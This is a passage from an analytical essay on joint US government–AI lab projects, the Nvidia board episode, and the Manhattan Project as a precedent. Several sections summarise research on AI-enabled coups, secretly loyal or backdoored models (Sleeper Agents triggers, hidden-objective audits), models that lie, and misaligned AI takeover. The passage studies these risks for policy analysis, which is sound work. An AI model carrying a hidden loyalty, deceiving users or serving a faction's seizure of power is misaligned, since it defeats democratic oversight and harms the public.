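Sanders's plan gives the public much more say over the companies than OpenAI's offer does, but it makes the company less able to check the government, since the government, which holds the other veto, would also have half of the company's votes. Officials used a nearly opposite arrangement when Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel, getting a "golden share" that lets the government veto plant closures and certain other business decisions. A golden share in a lab could give officials a veto over specified decisions without giving them a reason to want a higher share price. Deutscher notes that it is unclear whether officials will seek one.

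Michael opposes any government ownership of AI companies. BOL News reports that when a television interviewer asked him on 16 September whether the government should take stakes, he answered "I hope not". He said that the leading AI companies were already among the largest businesses in the world and that he did not want the government "to get in the middle". He would let companies develop their products and then have the government enforce existing law against those that fail to meet safety standards. He also warned against giving too much power to a small group of AI executives.

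He has a point about enforcement, because an agency that punishes a company in which the government holds shares reduces the value of public property. But his alternative gives the government no say until something has gone wrong. That may be tolerable when the problem is a faulty product, but much less so when someone tries to use a model against the government itself.

According to Il Foglio, Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, argued that labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic had suddenly begun to favor government intervention out of self-interest. He said they wanted to shift their legal liabilities, including those for copyright infringement, and to protect their finances from cheaper open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He predicted that many of Palantir's customers would sue the labs unless nationalization happened first.

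Federal law offers roughly this kind of protection. When a contractor infringes a copyright while working for the government with its authorization or consent, the owner can sue only the United States, in the Court of Federal Claims. The same rule covers a corporation that the government owns or controls. A lab inside a joint project might therefore escape some lawsuits at taxpayers' expense. But a 5 percent stake would not amount to control, and the rule would not obviously protect a company that had already trained a model for its own commercial purposes.

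Karp's timing is also off. OpenAI had been discussing its stake for more than a year, so its interest in a closer relationship was not sudden. Il Foglio also points out that neither Altman nor Amodei had mentioned nationalization in the calls for federal oversight he was responding to. Karp isn't a neutral critic either, since Palantir does a lot of government work and he has argued in a book for a partnership between the state and the software industry. None of this disproves his claim about motive. If he is right, a lab's leaders would have a private reason, unrelated to safety, to accept government direction, and might give up much of their veto as a result.

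### The "national champions"

In November 2026, the Commerce Department was preparing to name more than two dozen companies as AI "national champions", according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen*. They were expected to include Nvidia, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. A champion could get faster decisions on export licences, government support for its operations abroad and access to federal financing. The aim was to persuade foreign governments and businesses to buy American AI instead of Chinese products.

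On 16 November, the department announced 33 consortia, led by 19 "anchor" companies, for its American SI Exports Program. Each consortium brings together suppliers of hardware, data tools, models, cybersecurity and applications, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*. American commercial officers abroad will market the packages to foreign buyers. Selected consortia receive government support but no export contract. Industry groups had submitted 78 applications, which the department reviewed against requirements that included national security and foreign policy.

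Governments routinely promote their exporters, but the Commerce Department also enforces the controls on exporting advanced chips. An official who has spent a year selling a consortium's package to a foreign ministry may find it awkward to refuse an export licence for it. The companies also have a new benefit to lose if they offend the department.

So far, the programme creates the prospect of an exchange of favors, but there is no documented case of a licence being granted because the applicant was a champion. On the day it published the list, the department also issued a rule addressing a loophole through which Chinese AI developers had rented restricted chips in overseas data centers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Promotion had not stopped the department from enforcing its restrictions, at least while Congress and the press were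 watching closely.

### Trump and the Nvidia board

They were watching because of Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that the frontier labs need, though it is not a frontier lab itself. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had become a trusted adviser to the White House on AI and a large donor to Trump's ballroom project.

Trump and Huang's relationship began with a disagreement. The administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, and Trump later said he had considered breaking up Nvidia. Huang met him repeatedly, argued that the ban would help Chinese chipmakers, and found an ally in Sacks. In July the administration reversed the ban. It tied the reversal to a deal on rare-earth magnets, but insiders credited Huang, according to *How Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang won over Trump* (Mukherjee, 2025), though both explanations may be true.

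At a White House meeting in August 2025, Trump asked for 20 percent of Nvidia's chip sales to China in return for the export licences, and Huang offered 15, as Mint's *With billions at risk, Nvidia CEO buys his way out* recounts. Trump's technology staff had not reviewed the idea beforehand. This deal ties the two sides together more directly than most of the other arrangements do. The government can refuse an export licence for security reasons, but under these terms it would lose money each time it did.

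In late October 2026, the New York Times reported that American intelligence officials believed Alice Huang, a woman close to Jensen Huang but unrelated to him, was a Chinese intelligence asset. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought Nvidia's chips and faced allegations of helping them reach China. Beijing denied that she was a spy, and the Justice Department had reached no conclusion. Jensen Huang admitted to an affair with her on 8 November. After reports of a second affair, with an Nvidia executive, he resigned, which Nvidia announced on 12 November. The company lost about $1 trillion in market value within days.

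On 17 November, the board's chairman, Harvey Jones, said the directors did not intend to bring Huang back. They voted unanimously to reinstate him on 22 November, according to a regulatory filing cited in IBTimes UK's *Trump Reportedly Joined NVIDIA Board Call*. Trump took credit the next day. "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," he told CNBC, according to WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*. Semafor reported that Trump had dialed into a board meeting, which he did not confirm. Huang later testified that Vice President Vance had offered to make officials available to reassure the directors, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026).

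The evidence of influence is stronger here than in most episodes of this kind. The board changed its decision within a week, President Trump said he had caused the change, and his communications director said Trump was "totally involved". Nvidia said in its press release that advice from senior levels of government had made the board confident that Huang posed no national security risk, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Board Vote* (2026). Trump may still have exaggerated his part, because the directors also faced a collapsing share price and a petition with thousands of signatures, and they said that several meetings with Huang had convinced them that he was candid.

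Trump's reasons are less clear. He said that Huang's knowledge was irreplaceable and that a Chinese firm might hire him, and he admitted that the falling stock market had "probably" affected his thinking. Nvidia's shares rose 31 percent on the day of the announcement. Trump also had money at stake. He disclosed that his Nvidia holdings were worth between $12.5 million and $58 million at the end of 2025, up from at most $1.3 million a year earlier, according to Business Standard's *Why Trump pushed to bring Jensen Huang back on top*.

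The Financial Times estimated that the rally added between $1.3 million and $15 million to the value of Trump's shares on paper, if he still held them. The White House says that outside institutions manage his portfolio by copying indexes and that he cannot direct them. That answers the charge that he timed a purchase, but he would still benefit from a higher price. The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators* reports that Huang testified he had not known of the holdings and did not think Trump expected anything in return.

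Whatever the motive, the episode shows how one veto can remove another. The directors could keep Huang out, and the government could investigate him. Trump said the directors had asked for assurances about national security and that his administration gave them, "at least with everything we know" (TheWrap, *Trump Reportedly Joined Nvidia Board Meeting to Push for Jensen Huang's Return*). But the Justice Department was still looking into Alice Huang and conducting a criminal investigation involving Megaspeed. The President used the government's authority on security to overcome the board's doubts before the government had finished investigating.

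Huang did not win over the whole government. The Commerce Department added Megaspeed to its trade blacklist on the day Nvidia announced his return, although House Democrats were investigating whether Nvidia holdings linked to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family had influenced Lutnick's earlier decisions. House lawmakers questioned Huang for more than 11 hours on 1 December. Two days later, senators from both parties attacked him at a public Banking Committee hearing called by the committee's Republican chairman. The committee also authorized a subpoena for Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

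If Congress also had a veto and would independently consent to abusive orders 20 percent of the time, the 16 percent in the earlier example would fall to 3.2 percent. But Congress had no veto over Huang's return, and the hearings began after the board had voted. Members of Congress knew what to ask largely because reporters had exposed the affair and a listed company had to disclose who was running it. In a secret project, they would have to rely on the two leaderships, or on an insider willing to break the rules, to tell them what had happened.

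## How control of the project could become control of the state

Even if the two leaderships agreed on everything, they would control only an AI project. To control the country, they would need soldiers, police, tax officials and judges to obey them, and many of those people would refuse to arrest the opposition or ignore an election result. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published by the research organization Forethought, argues that advanced AI could remove this obstacle and allow a very small group, or even one person, to seize power in an established democracy.

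### Why rulers have needed other people

Even dictators depend on others to carry out their orders, and attempts to seize power often fail because too few people cooperate. In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor, but civil servants refused to work for him and a general strike shut down the city. He gave up after four days. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Commanders later testified that they had been ordered to drag lawmakers out. The soldiers largely held back, 190 lawmakers voted to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it.

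Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A leader who wants to take or keep power illegally needs many people to cooperate.
2. AI systems will become able to do most of those people's work.
3. Whoever controls the systems can decide whose orders they follow.
4. A leader who controls enough of the systems can therefore do without most of the people, whose refusal no longer matters.

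Plotters may need to control only a small part of the armed forces to seize power. A few battalions have sometimes carried out a successful coup when the plotters could keep the rest of the army from intervening. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar name three factors that raise the risk of a coup using AI: AI systems loyal to a few leaders, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the best models. Their argument concerns AI that matches or surpasses top human experts in the skills needed to seize power, so it doesn't imply that anyone could do this with today's chatbots.

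### AI systems loyal to a few leaders

A head of state could replace people with obedient AI systems openly, gradually and mostly within the law. Each replacement would have an ordinary justification, since an AI analyst costs less than a human one and a drone doesn't put a pilot at risk. But each would also remove someone who might have resisted an illegal order, much as automating research would remove dissent inside a lab.

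In a joint project, the executives would supply systems that could do the work of soldiers and civil servants, and the officials would have the authority to deploy them. Neither side could easily do both. Whether the project's leaders could use these systems to take control of the state would depend largely on which orders the systems refuse, and recent American policy does not encourage refusals. Hegseth's "any lawful use" clause leaves room for a model to refuse an illegal order, but the department's lawyers would probably decide what was legal. The D.C. Circuit recognized that commanders need weapons that work, but a weapon that never refuses an order will also carry out unlawful ones.

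Replacing an army would also require both robots and software, which Congress would have to fund over years of purchases. Those purchases would give the public some warning, although members of Congress might approve each one on its military merits without considering their combined effect.

### Secret loyalties

A leader who could not openly replace people might instead rely on an AI system that was secretly loyal to that leader. The system would behave well in tests and ordinary use, and would serve the leader only when it mattered. The army might buy it believing that it followed the lawful chain of command.

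Researchers have produced simple versions of this in the laboratory. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behavior. However, those models responded to a crude trigger. A model that could recognize a political opportunity and act on it competently for a particular person would be far more sophisticated.

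In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) deliberately gave a model a hidden goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. This was one experiment with one fairly simple goal, but it suggests that auditors need much more access than an ordinary customer gets.

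Joint control could help expose secret loyalties trained into the AI. Officials have a strong reason to look for a loyalty to the company, and executives have a reason to look for one to the officials. Government lawyers have already raised a related concern, arguing that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future Claude. But this mutual suspicion protects the public only if both sides have experts who can inspect the training, and neither side's leaders would expose a loyalty that served them both. If AI systems do most of the work of training their successors, a model with a secret loyalty might also pass it on, even after everyone who inserted it had left.

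### Exclusive access

Exclusive access means that only a small group can use the most capable models. If those models were far ahead of any others, the group would have better advice than its opponents on strategy, persuasion, cyber operations and weapons development. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think the group could use that advantage to gain power until it was able to stage a coup.

Much of the early political use of the AGI might be legal. A President could ask it for the best way to divide a hostile committee, and an executive could ask it how to win over a regulator. Neither request would be an obvious crime, and opponents might notice that they kept losing without knowing that the AGI had played a part.

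The security measures that Aschenbrenner wants for a joint project would make exclusive access more likely. Clearances and secure rooms that keep out Chinese spies also keep out senators, judges and reporters. A commercial lab has a reason to sell its best model eventually, because its rivals are selling theirs, but a project that Congress funds and protects from competition doesn't need customers.

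The three risk factors can strengthen one another. Someone with exclusive access to a superhuman model could use it to give AI systems a well-hidden loyalty, and those systems could then take over work that people used to do. Some of the premises have much better evidence than others.

| Premise | Evidence in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Rulers need many people to cooperate | Strong historical evidence, including from failed coups |
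| AI could do enough of those people's work | A forecast. AI does a growing share of coding and research, mostly under supervision, but very little soldiering or policing |
| The systems would obey illegal orders | Partial evidence. Researchers have cheaply retrained open-weight models to stop refusing harmful requests, but nobody has tested a state staffed by AI |
| A hidden loyalty could survive inspection | Partial evidence from simple laboratory models. A loyalty capable of long-term plotting is a forecast |
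| A few people would have a much better model than everyone else | Labs do use models internally before release. A lead large enough to decide a struggle for power is a forecast |
| A leader would try to seize power this way | Leaders in many countries have tried to evade elections and courts. How often AI would tempt them to is a guess |

Successful military coups are very rare in rich, long-established democracies, but that is reassuring only as long as the causes remain. AI could make such coups more common if they are rare mainly because plotters cannot find enough willing people. It would change less if the reason is that few leaders in these countries want to attempt one. The two explanations are hard to separate using the historical record, since a leader who expects soldiers to refuse will usually not try.

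### One project or several

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024) compares having one AGI project with having several. Davidson and Hadshar published it a few months before *AI-Enabled Coups* and called it a rough research note. They define centralization as only one project doing pre-training, the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Several projects under strict regulation therefore don't count as centralized, even if a government agency must approve every large training run.

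They expect a single project to reduce competition within the West, though perhaps not by much, because teams inside one project can still race each other and regulation could slow several companies down without merging them. Competition can also improve safety, because rivals examine each other's models and publish safety research to look responsible.

It is unclear how a single project would affect the race between the United States and China. If the United States put all its compute into one project, it might go faster and build a lead that it could later use to pause. But a single project might also be more bureaucratic and less inventive, and China might respond by combining its own labs or blockading Taiwan. Pausing could also become harder, because a government that had merged its labs to beat China would find it awkward to explain why it was waiting.

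It is also unclear whether a single project would be safer from theft than several labs. It would have fewer security systems to defend and would get more help from the government. But it would also be a much more attractive target, and China might attack it earlier and harder. If it grew large enough, it might even give thieves more opportunities than several labs would. For example, a spy could try to recruit any of 300 people at three labs with 100 employees each, or any of 1,000 at a national project of that size.

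Some critics answer that several labs are only as secure as the weakest one. Suppose a thief has a 50 percent chance of breaking into a single project. If the thief has to split the effort among three labs, with an independent 33 percent chance at each, the chance of getting into at least one is 1 − 0.67³, or about 70 percent. For three labs to be as safe as the single project, the chance at each would have to fall to about 21 percent. Davidson and Hadshar think the government could provide or require strong security at several labs, but admit they are not security experts. The critics' point is probably one of the better arguments for a single project, especially if stealing one copy of the weights is as damaging as stealing three.

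Davidson and Hadshar are most confident about the concentration of power, which they expect a single project to increase for several reasons:

- It would have more resources than any one of several projects.
- There would be fewer outside experts with the skill and the incentive to expose wrongdoing, including secret loyalties.
- Without competitors, the project would have less reason to sell its best models, so the rest of society would have worse AI.
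- It would work more closely with the government. There is only one President, who can give one project far more attention than each of six.

A government could limit some of this by letting many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them, or by forbidding the project to lobby or invest in media companies. But officials who adopt such rules can also drop them, whereas a competing lab must keep offering people good models to stay in business. Davidson and Hadshar ask what would stop a project from ignoring its checks and balances "once it has huge amounts of power".

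Their best guess is that centralization is probably bad on balance because it would concentrate power, though they call the question very unclear. They think the choice between one project and several matters much less than whether the chosen arrangement is a good or bad version of its kind. They would rather improve whichever arrangement arrives than campaign for a single project.

They also deny that a single project is inevitable. Rising training costs may reduce the number of competitors, but if the revenue from AGI is more than twice the cost of training it, two projects can split the revenue and still cover their costs. Aschenbrenner expects the labs to merge for reasons of national security, which this economic argument does not address. They reply to him that officials can get heavily involved through contracts and partnerships without merging the labs.

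### Do several projects mean several chances of disaster?

Another objection is that any AGI could turn out to be dangerous, so every extra project adds another chance of building a dangerous one. Critics who make this argument think one disastrous system would do more harm than one safe system could prevent, because it is easier to kill or threaten people than to protect all of them. They want one careful project that builds as few systems as possible and uses each safe one to improve the odds that the next is safe.

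Davidson and Hadshar reply that more projects also mean more attempts to build AI safely. One competent lab could find a reliable training method and share it, or produce convincing evidence that ordinary methods lead to power-seeking AI, which would push every lab and regulator to respond. To see both effects, suppose each project has an independent 40 percent chance of building a system that reliably does what its developers intend, and otherwise builds a dangerous one.

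| Number of projects | Chance of at least one reliable system | Chance of at least one dangerous system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | 78% | 94% |
| 5 | 92% | 99% |

Having more projects raises both the chance that at least one system is reliable and the chance that at least one is dangerous. More projects are better if a reliable system can usually contain a dangerous one, but fewer are better if a single dangerous system is enough to cause a catastrophe. Both effects would be weaker if the labs used similar methods, because they would tend to fail together.

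The critics doubt that companies would give a valuable safety method to competitors, or that customers would reward a lab for safety they could not see. One author later moved some way towards the critics' view, because several companies had released models that blatantly lied and customers kept using them. He still thought that two projects were probably better than one, but also that two were probably better than six. That view fits the calculation reasonably well, since a second project adds an independent check, while each further project adds less of a check and increases racing.

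### How much depends on the risk of losing control

The case against centralization also depends on how likely AI is to escape human control. Forethought puts the chance of doom from misaligned AI below 10 percent, a lower estimate than many researchers give. Someone who thinks the risk is much higher might accept a greater risk of dictatorship to reduce it.

Suppose that, compared with several projects, a single project would cut the chance of an AI takeover by a fifth but add 5 percentage points to the chance of a permanent dictatorship, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. A single project is then safer only if the chance of takeover with several projects is above 25 percent. For example, it would lower a 50 percent chance of takeover by 10 points, which outweighs the added risk of dictatorship, but would lower a 10 percent chance by only 2 points, which does not.

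Davidson and Hadshar doubt that the danger of AI takeover or of spreading destructive technology outweighs the danger of concentrated power, but they say they haven't modeled this and accept that they could be wrong. A high estimate of takeover risk supports centralization only if a single project makes takeover less likely, and they think it might not, because China could speed up in response. If a single project made takeover more likely, a higher estimate would count further against centralization. The disagreement over how China would respond therefore matters at least as much as the estimate of takeover risk.

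### Private labs could seize power too

Keeping the labs separate wouldn't rule out a coup by one of them. If a company automated its research and pulled far ahead, it could have exclusive access to the best models even if it still had several rivals. Its leaders could also make the systems they sold to the army secretly loyal to them. *AI-Enabled Coups* covers company leaders as well as heads of state for these reasons.

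Davidson and Hadshar say they are very concerned about a leading company gaining a decisive advantage, but they think governments could make this very unlikely. Outsiders could oversee how the company trains and uses its models. Governments could require it to offer cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, so that it could not keep their abilities to itself. They could also require it to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute as its best, a measure that counts improvements in method as well as hardware. They say the company would still be hugely powerful under these rules.

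These measures require a government willing to impose them on a company it may depend on, and they give more people access to dangerous weights. Davidson and Hadshar recognize a related problem, which is that good versions of both arrangements depend on the US government doing a good job. A government that could be trusted to restrain five labs might also run one well, and a captured or incompetent government would probably fail at both. Even under a bad government, though, the leaders of separate labs can compete with and expose each other, and a company that tries to seize power starts without an army.

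### The danger of winning a race

The case for a single national project usually rests on fear of China. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) draw the opposite conclusion from the same fear. They examine the argument that the United States must build superintelligence first because the first country to have it would gain a decisive military advantage. They neither defend nor reject that assumption, but ask what would follow if it were true, and find three dangers.

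A rival that expected the United States to gain a decisive military advantage from AGI might attack data centers or chip factories before the project was finished. The developers might also lose control of a system assumed to be capable of defeating the world's strongest armies. Even if they kept control, the people in charge of the project would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in their own country. Those people might be the leaders of one company, the head of a national project or part of the national security establishment. Katzke and Futerman think that a coup would then become far more likely and that democracy would depend on the goodwill and competence of a few people.

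Racing makes the domestic danger worse because the project must hurry and keep secrets. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence compatible with democracy would need to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, much as soldiers should refuse illegal orders. Writing those principles and testing whether the system follows them take time and public debate, and a race allows little of either.

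The power to defeat other countries does not necessarily give a leader control of their own. American Presidents have commanded nuclear weapons since 1945 without becoming dictators, because a President cannot use a warhead to collect taxes or run a ministry. Katzke and Futerman's conclusion therefore also needs the premise in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could do the work of the people on whom rulers depend. That premise is plausible on their assumptions, since a superintelligence strong enough to defeat another great power could probably do this work too. It would be much less secure for an AI that was only very good at a task such as finding submarines.

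Other critics of racing don't count damage to democracy at home among its main dangers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) lists being overtaken by a rival, provoking a war and losing control of AI. Those dangers would exist even in a race between two perfectly governed countries, whereas Katzke and Futerman's third danger concerns what the winners might do to their fellow citizens.

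That third danger also complicates Katzke and Futerman's proposed solution. They describe the race as a trust dilemma, a game in which each country prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. In their example, both countries get 10 points if both hold back and 1 point each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 points and the other gets 0. If the chance that the other country holds back is *q*, restraint is worth 10*q* points on average, and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. Restraint is the better choice whenever *q* is above one in nine, so even modest trust would be enough, and inspections could provide it.

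These payoffs are for countries, but leaders make the decisions. Suppose a leader would personally rule the country after winning, and so values racing alone at 12 points instead of 2. That leader does better by racing whatever the rival does, getting 12 points instead of 10 if the rival holds back and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma for the leader, who would race even if sure that the rival wouldn't. Katzke and Futerman treat each state as a single rational actor that cares about its survival, which leaves out the conflict between leaders and citizens in the third danger they describe. Verification could still work by making a secret project hard to hide, but it would have to restrain leaders who wanted to cheat as well as reassure those who didn't.

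### Training AGI in secret

Secrecy speeds up a race and also determines who can object. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (AI Futures Project, April 2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, guessed that the public typically heard of a lab's new capability about three to nine months after the lab had it. He expects the leaders of an AGI project to keep their system secret for longer, while it automates their research and builds something still more powerful. They would fear public backlash, faster competitors and an order to stop.

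By default, he thinks, only a few dozen people would be responsible for checking whether the newest systems could be trusted. A similarly small group of company leaders and executive branch officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. The same group would also decide whether the security team could use AI to look for employees who leaked information, whether the legal team could use it against people suing the company, and whom the AI should side with if the company and the government came into conflict.

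Kokotajlo argues that even executives with bad intentions would want to tell the President about the technology. If they didn't, an employee could go to the White House, and an alarmed President might shut the project down. If they had already told him that the technology was dangerous and that they needed help keeping it from China, he would probably regard the same employee as a traitor. The White House could then help prevent leaks and discredit anyone who spoke out. It would have few experts of its own to judge the company's safety claims, since every expert it brought in would be another possible leak.

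This gives the two leaderships a reason to cooperate that doesn't depend on money or old friendships. The executives get protection, and the President gets the technology and a say in its use. Kokotajlo's prediction about their motives is speculative, but the early steps don't require a conspiracy. A company worried about Chinese spies has a good reason to call the White House, and the call affects whistleblowers in much the same way whatever the motive.

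He thinks the most likely result is a misaligned superhuman system that the project's leaders believe is safe, a much gloomier view than Forethought's. If the system did follow its instructions, the small group would have unprecedented power and could use it to take over the government. Leaders who never planned a coup could also end up with a strong reason to hold on to control. If they had taken reckless risks, they might worry that they would face trial once they gave up power, and ask their AI how to avoid it.

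Kokotajlo once opposed openness. He thought announcing progress would make rivals race harder, and that the best protection was for responsible people to reach AGI first. He changed his mind because he came to think that rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway, that the Chinese government would learn of an American project even if Americans didn't, and that even good people would be tempted to abuse so much power.

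He doesn't want labs to publish their weights, because terrorists could use them. He wants company leaders to promise publicly not to train AGI in secret, and governments to back this up with reporting rules. Once a model passed a certain score, the lab would have to publish what its best internal systems could do. At least 10,000 outside researchers would get monitored access to every model in internal use. The lab would also publish a safety case, a document explaining why it believes it isn't endangering the public, and employees could criticize the safety case without asking permission.

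Kokotajlo is not confident about the details, and openness has a drawback that he doesn't address in his argument about China. Rival American labs are probably worse at spying on each other than a foreign intelligence service is, so they could learn more from the announcements than China would. That would speed them up and help them catch up with the leader, which would make racing worse but exclusive access harder to keep. Someone who worries more about a coup than about losing control of AI might accept this trade-off.

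He acknowledges that the same few people would still make the decisions under his proposals. Outside researchers could show that a model was dangerous or that it favored its makers, but they could not stop the lab from using it. Their findings would matter if they reached Congress, a court or the voters while these institutions or the public still had some power over the project. A reporting rule that took effect only after the lab had a decisive lead would come too late.

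## What the atomic bomb project shows about control

Calls for a "Manhattan Project" for AGI refer to the closest precedent in American history, the secret US Army programme that built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1946. Scientists did the research, and private companies operated most of the plants. Congress funded the programme while knowing almost nothing about what the money was for, and it did not pass a law on who should control atomic weapons until nearly a year after the Army dropped two on Japan.

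### A short chain of command

President Roosevelt made the main decisions with very few advisers. On 9 October 1941, he met Vice President Henry Wallace and Vannevar Bush, the engineer who headed the government's wartime research office. According to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), the Department of Energy's official history, he told Bush to find out whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost, but not to start production without his permission. A Top Policy Group soon became responsible for broad policy. Its members were Bush, his deputy James Conant, Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff. In January 1942, Roosevelt sent Bush back a report on the bomb's feasibility with a handwritten OK and the advice to keep it in his own safe.

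The Army took over construction that summer because it knew how to build large plants and keep them secret. In September, it put the whole project under Leslie Groves, who had overseen the building of the Pentagon. A Military Policy Committee with one representative each from the Army, the Navy and Bush's office supervised him. Groves had a say in the committee's size. Stimson had proposed seven or nine members, but Groves preferred three because he could keep three people well informed, according to the encyclopedia entry *Military Policy Committee*.

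Within two days of his appointment, Groves acquired a site in Tennessee that his predecessor had hesitated to buy and got the project a higher priority for scarce materials. Gosling writes that no single decision created the project. By the time Roosevelt approved full-scale plants in December 1942, his earlier decisions had made that approval inevitable. The report he approved itemized $500 million of spending, and the project eventually cost about $2.2 billion.

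In the spring of 1945, with a usable bomb only months away, an Interim Committee met to advise on its use and on postwar atomic policy. The members included Bush, Conant, officials from the Navy and State departments, and James Byrnes, the future secretary of state. Four leading physicists advised them, and executives from DuPont, Westinghouse, Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman attended one meeting. None of the members was then serving in Congress. The committee recommended dropping the bomb without warning on a war plant surrounded by workers' homes.

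President Truman had looser control over the bomb's use than his successors would have. Groves wrote the bombing order of 25 July, and Stimson and Marshall issued it. It listed four Japanese cities and made the exact date depend on the weather. On 9 August, a crew found its main target, Kokura, under cloud and bombed Nagasaki instead. Truman held back a third bomb only after word arrived the next day that Japan was ready to surrender on one condition.

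### Who knew about the bomb

The project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, and many of them learned what they had been working on from radio reports about Hiroshima. *Life* magazine estimated that month that no more than a few dozen people in the country had known the project's full meaning, and that perhaps a thousand others had known it involved atoms. Groves kept these numbers low by telling people only what they needed for their own jobs. Shapin notes in *Loose Talk* that the most important people restricted in this way included many of the elite scientists, who were used to talking fairly openly.

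High office did not guarantee knowledge of the project. Wallace belonged to the Top Policy Group while he was vice president, but Truman was not given a place in it when he succeeded Wallace in January 1945. Truman became president when Roosevelt died on 12 April, but he did not receive a full briefing, which took 45 minutes, until 25 April. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the project, and other spies had been informing Soviet intelligence since 1942. For a few months, the Soviet government probably knew more about the bomb than the vice president of the United States did. This is a good precedent for Kokotajlo's prediction that China would find out about a secret AGI project even if Americans didn't.

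Truman may not have fully understood the plan even after his briefings. The historian Alex Wellerstein told Will Thomas that he came to doubt Truman understood it because Truman wrote in his journal in July that "the target will be a purely military one". Hiroshima was a military center, but nearly 300,000 people lived there. The entry may also reflect what Truman wanted to believe, since Stimson had told him in June that the Interim Committee favored an attack without warning.

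### What Congress paid for

At first, the War Department paid for the bomb project with money Congress had approved for other things, such as the work of the Army Corps of Engineers. By 1944 that money was no longer enough, so Stimson, Bush and Marshall went to the Speaker of the House and a few other leaders. Congress then approved $800 million under the heading "expediting production". Only seven or eight legislators knew what the money was for, according to the reporter Catie Edmondson in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*. She searched the floor debates and found no one who had questioned the item.

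The participants also avoided writing things down. One senator learned of a secret meeting by telephone an hour beforehand and was instructed not to tell even his staff. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (the Smyth Report), the official account released days after Hiroshima, acknowledges that records from the project's early period often did not mention the bomb. An investigator relying on those records would have had trouble establishing who had agreed to what.

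Some members of Congress noticed the spending anyway. Truman, while still a senator, led a committee on waste in the war effort, and the War Department refused to let it visit the project's site in Washington State. Albert Engel, a Republican on the House subcommittee for military spending, was more persistent. *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (Patterson, 1945) describes a meeting between Engel and Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war. Patterson supervised the "expediting production" money, yet he told Engel and two colleagues that he did not know the nature of the project. Engel replied that he would demand an investigation unless he learned more.

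A House debate was due that Wednesday, so Engel could have caused trouble almost at once. Patterson recommended giving him a rough breakdown of the costs of land, housing and roads, and suggested letting a few discreet members of Congress tour the two main sites. Engel eventually visited the plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. His threat to complain publicly had won him some information, but only about wasteful spending. He could not ask whether the country should build the weapon, because he did not know about it.

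### The scientists before and after Hiroshima

The physicists had great influence while few other people understood that a bomb might be possible. Leo Szilard helped Albert Einstein write the letter that got Roosevelt's attention in 1939, and Ernest Lawrence's complaints in 1941 helped speed up the research. Their influence weakened when the Army arrived. The reactor scientists in Chicago learned that a private company would build and run the production plants they had expected to control. Goldberg (1995) writes in *Groves and the Scientists* that Groves considered the scientists' work crucial but only one of many critical components.

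The scientists' expertise still let them act without permission. Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago work, had the first experimental reactor built at a sports ground in the city without telling Groves or the project's scientific committee. When they found out, they worried about a runaway reaction in a crowded city, and over several days they relied on other physicists to satisfy them that the danger was small.

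The Franck Report, written in June 1945 by a group of Chicago scientists led by James Franck, argued that using the bomb on Japan without first demonstrating it in an uninhabited area would start an arms race that only international control could stop. The Interim Committee's four physicists disagreed because they did not believe a demonstration would make Japan surrender, and the committee sided with them.

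By then, the Chicago scientists had little work left to withhold. Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bombs, had settled the design of the uranium bomb in February and that of the plutonium bomb in March. Conant had moved as many scientists as he could spare from Chicago and Oak Ridge to Los Alamos the previous autumn. Even if the whole Chicago laboratory had stopped work, the Army would probably have had its bombs that summer.

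After Hiroshima, scientists could speak publicly, and people wanted to hear from them. The Interim Committee had drafted a peacetime law that would give control of atomic energy to a nine-member board with a strong military presence. This draft became the May-Johnson bill of October 1945. Groves, Bush and Conant supported it, but many scientists in Chicago and Oak Ridge feared that the military would keep control of their research. Under the bill, a breach of secrecy could bring ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine, according to Gosling, though Garisto's *December 1945* puts the fine at $10,000.

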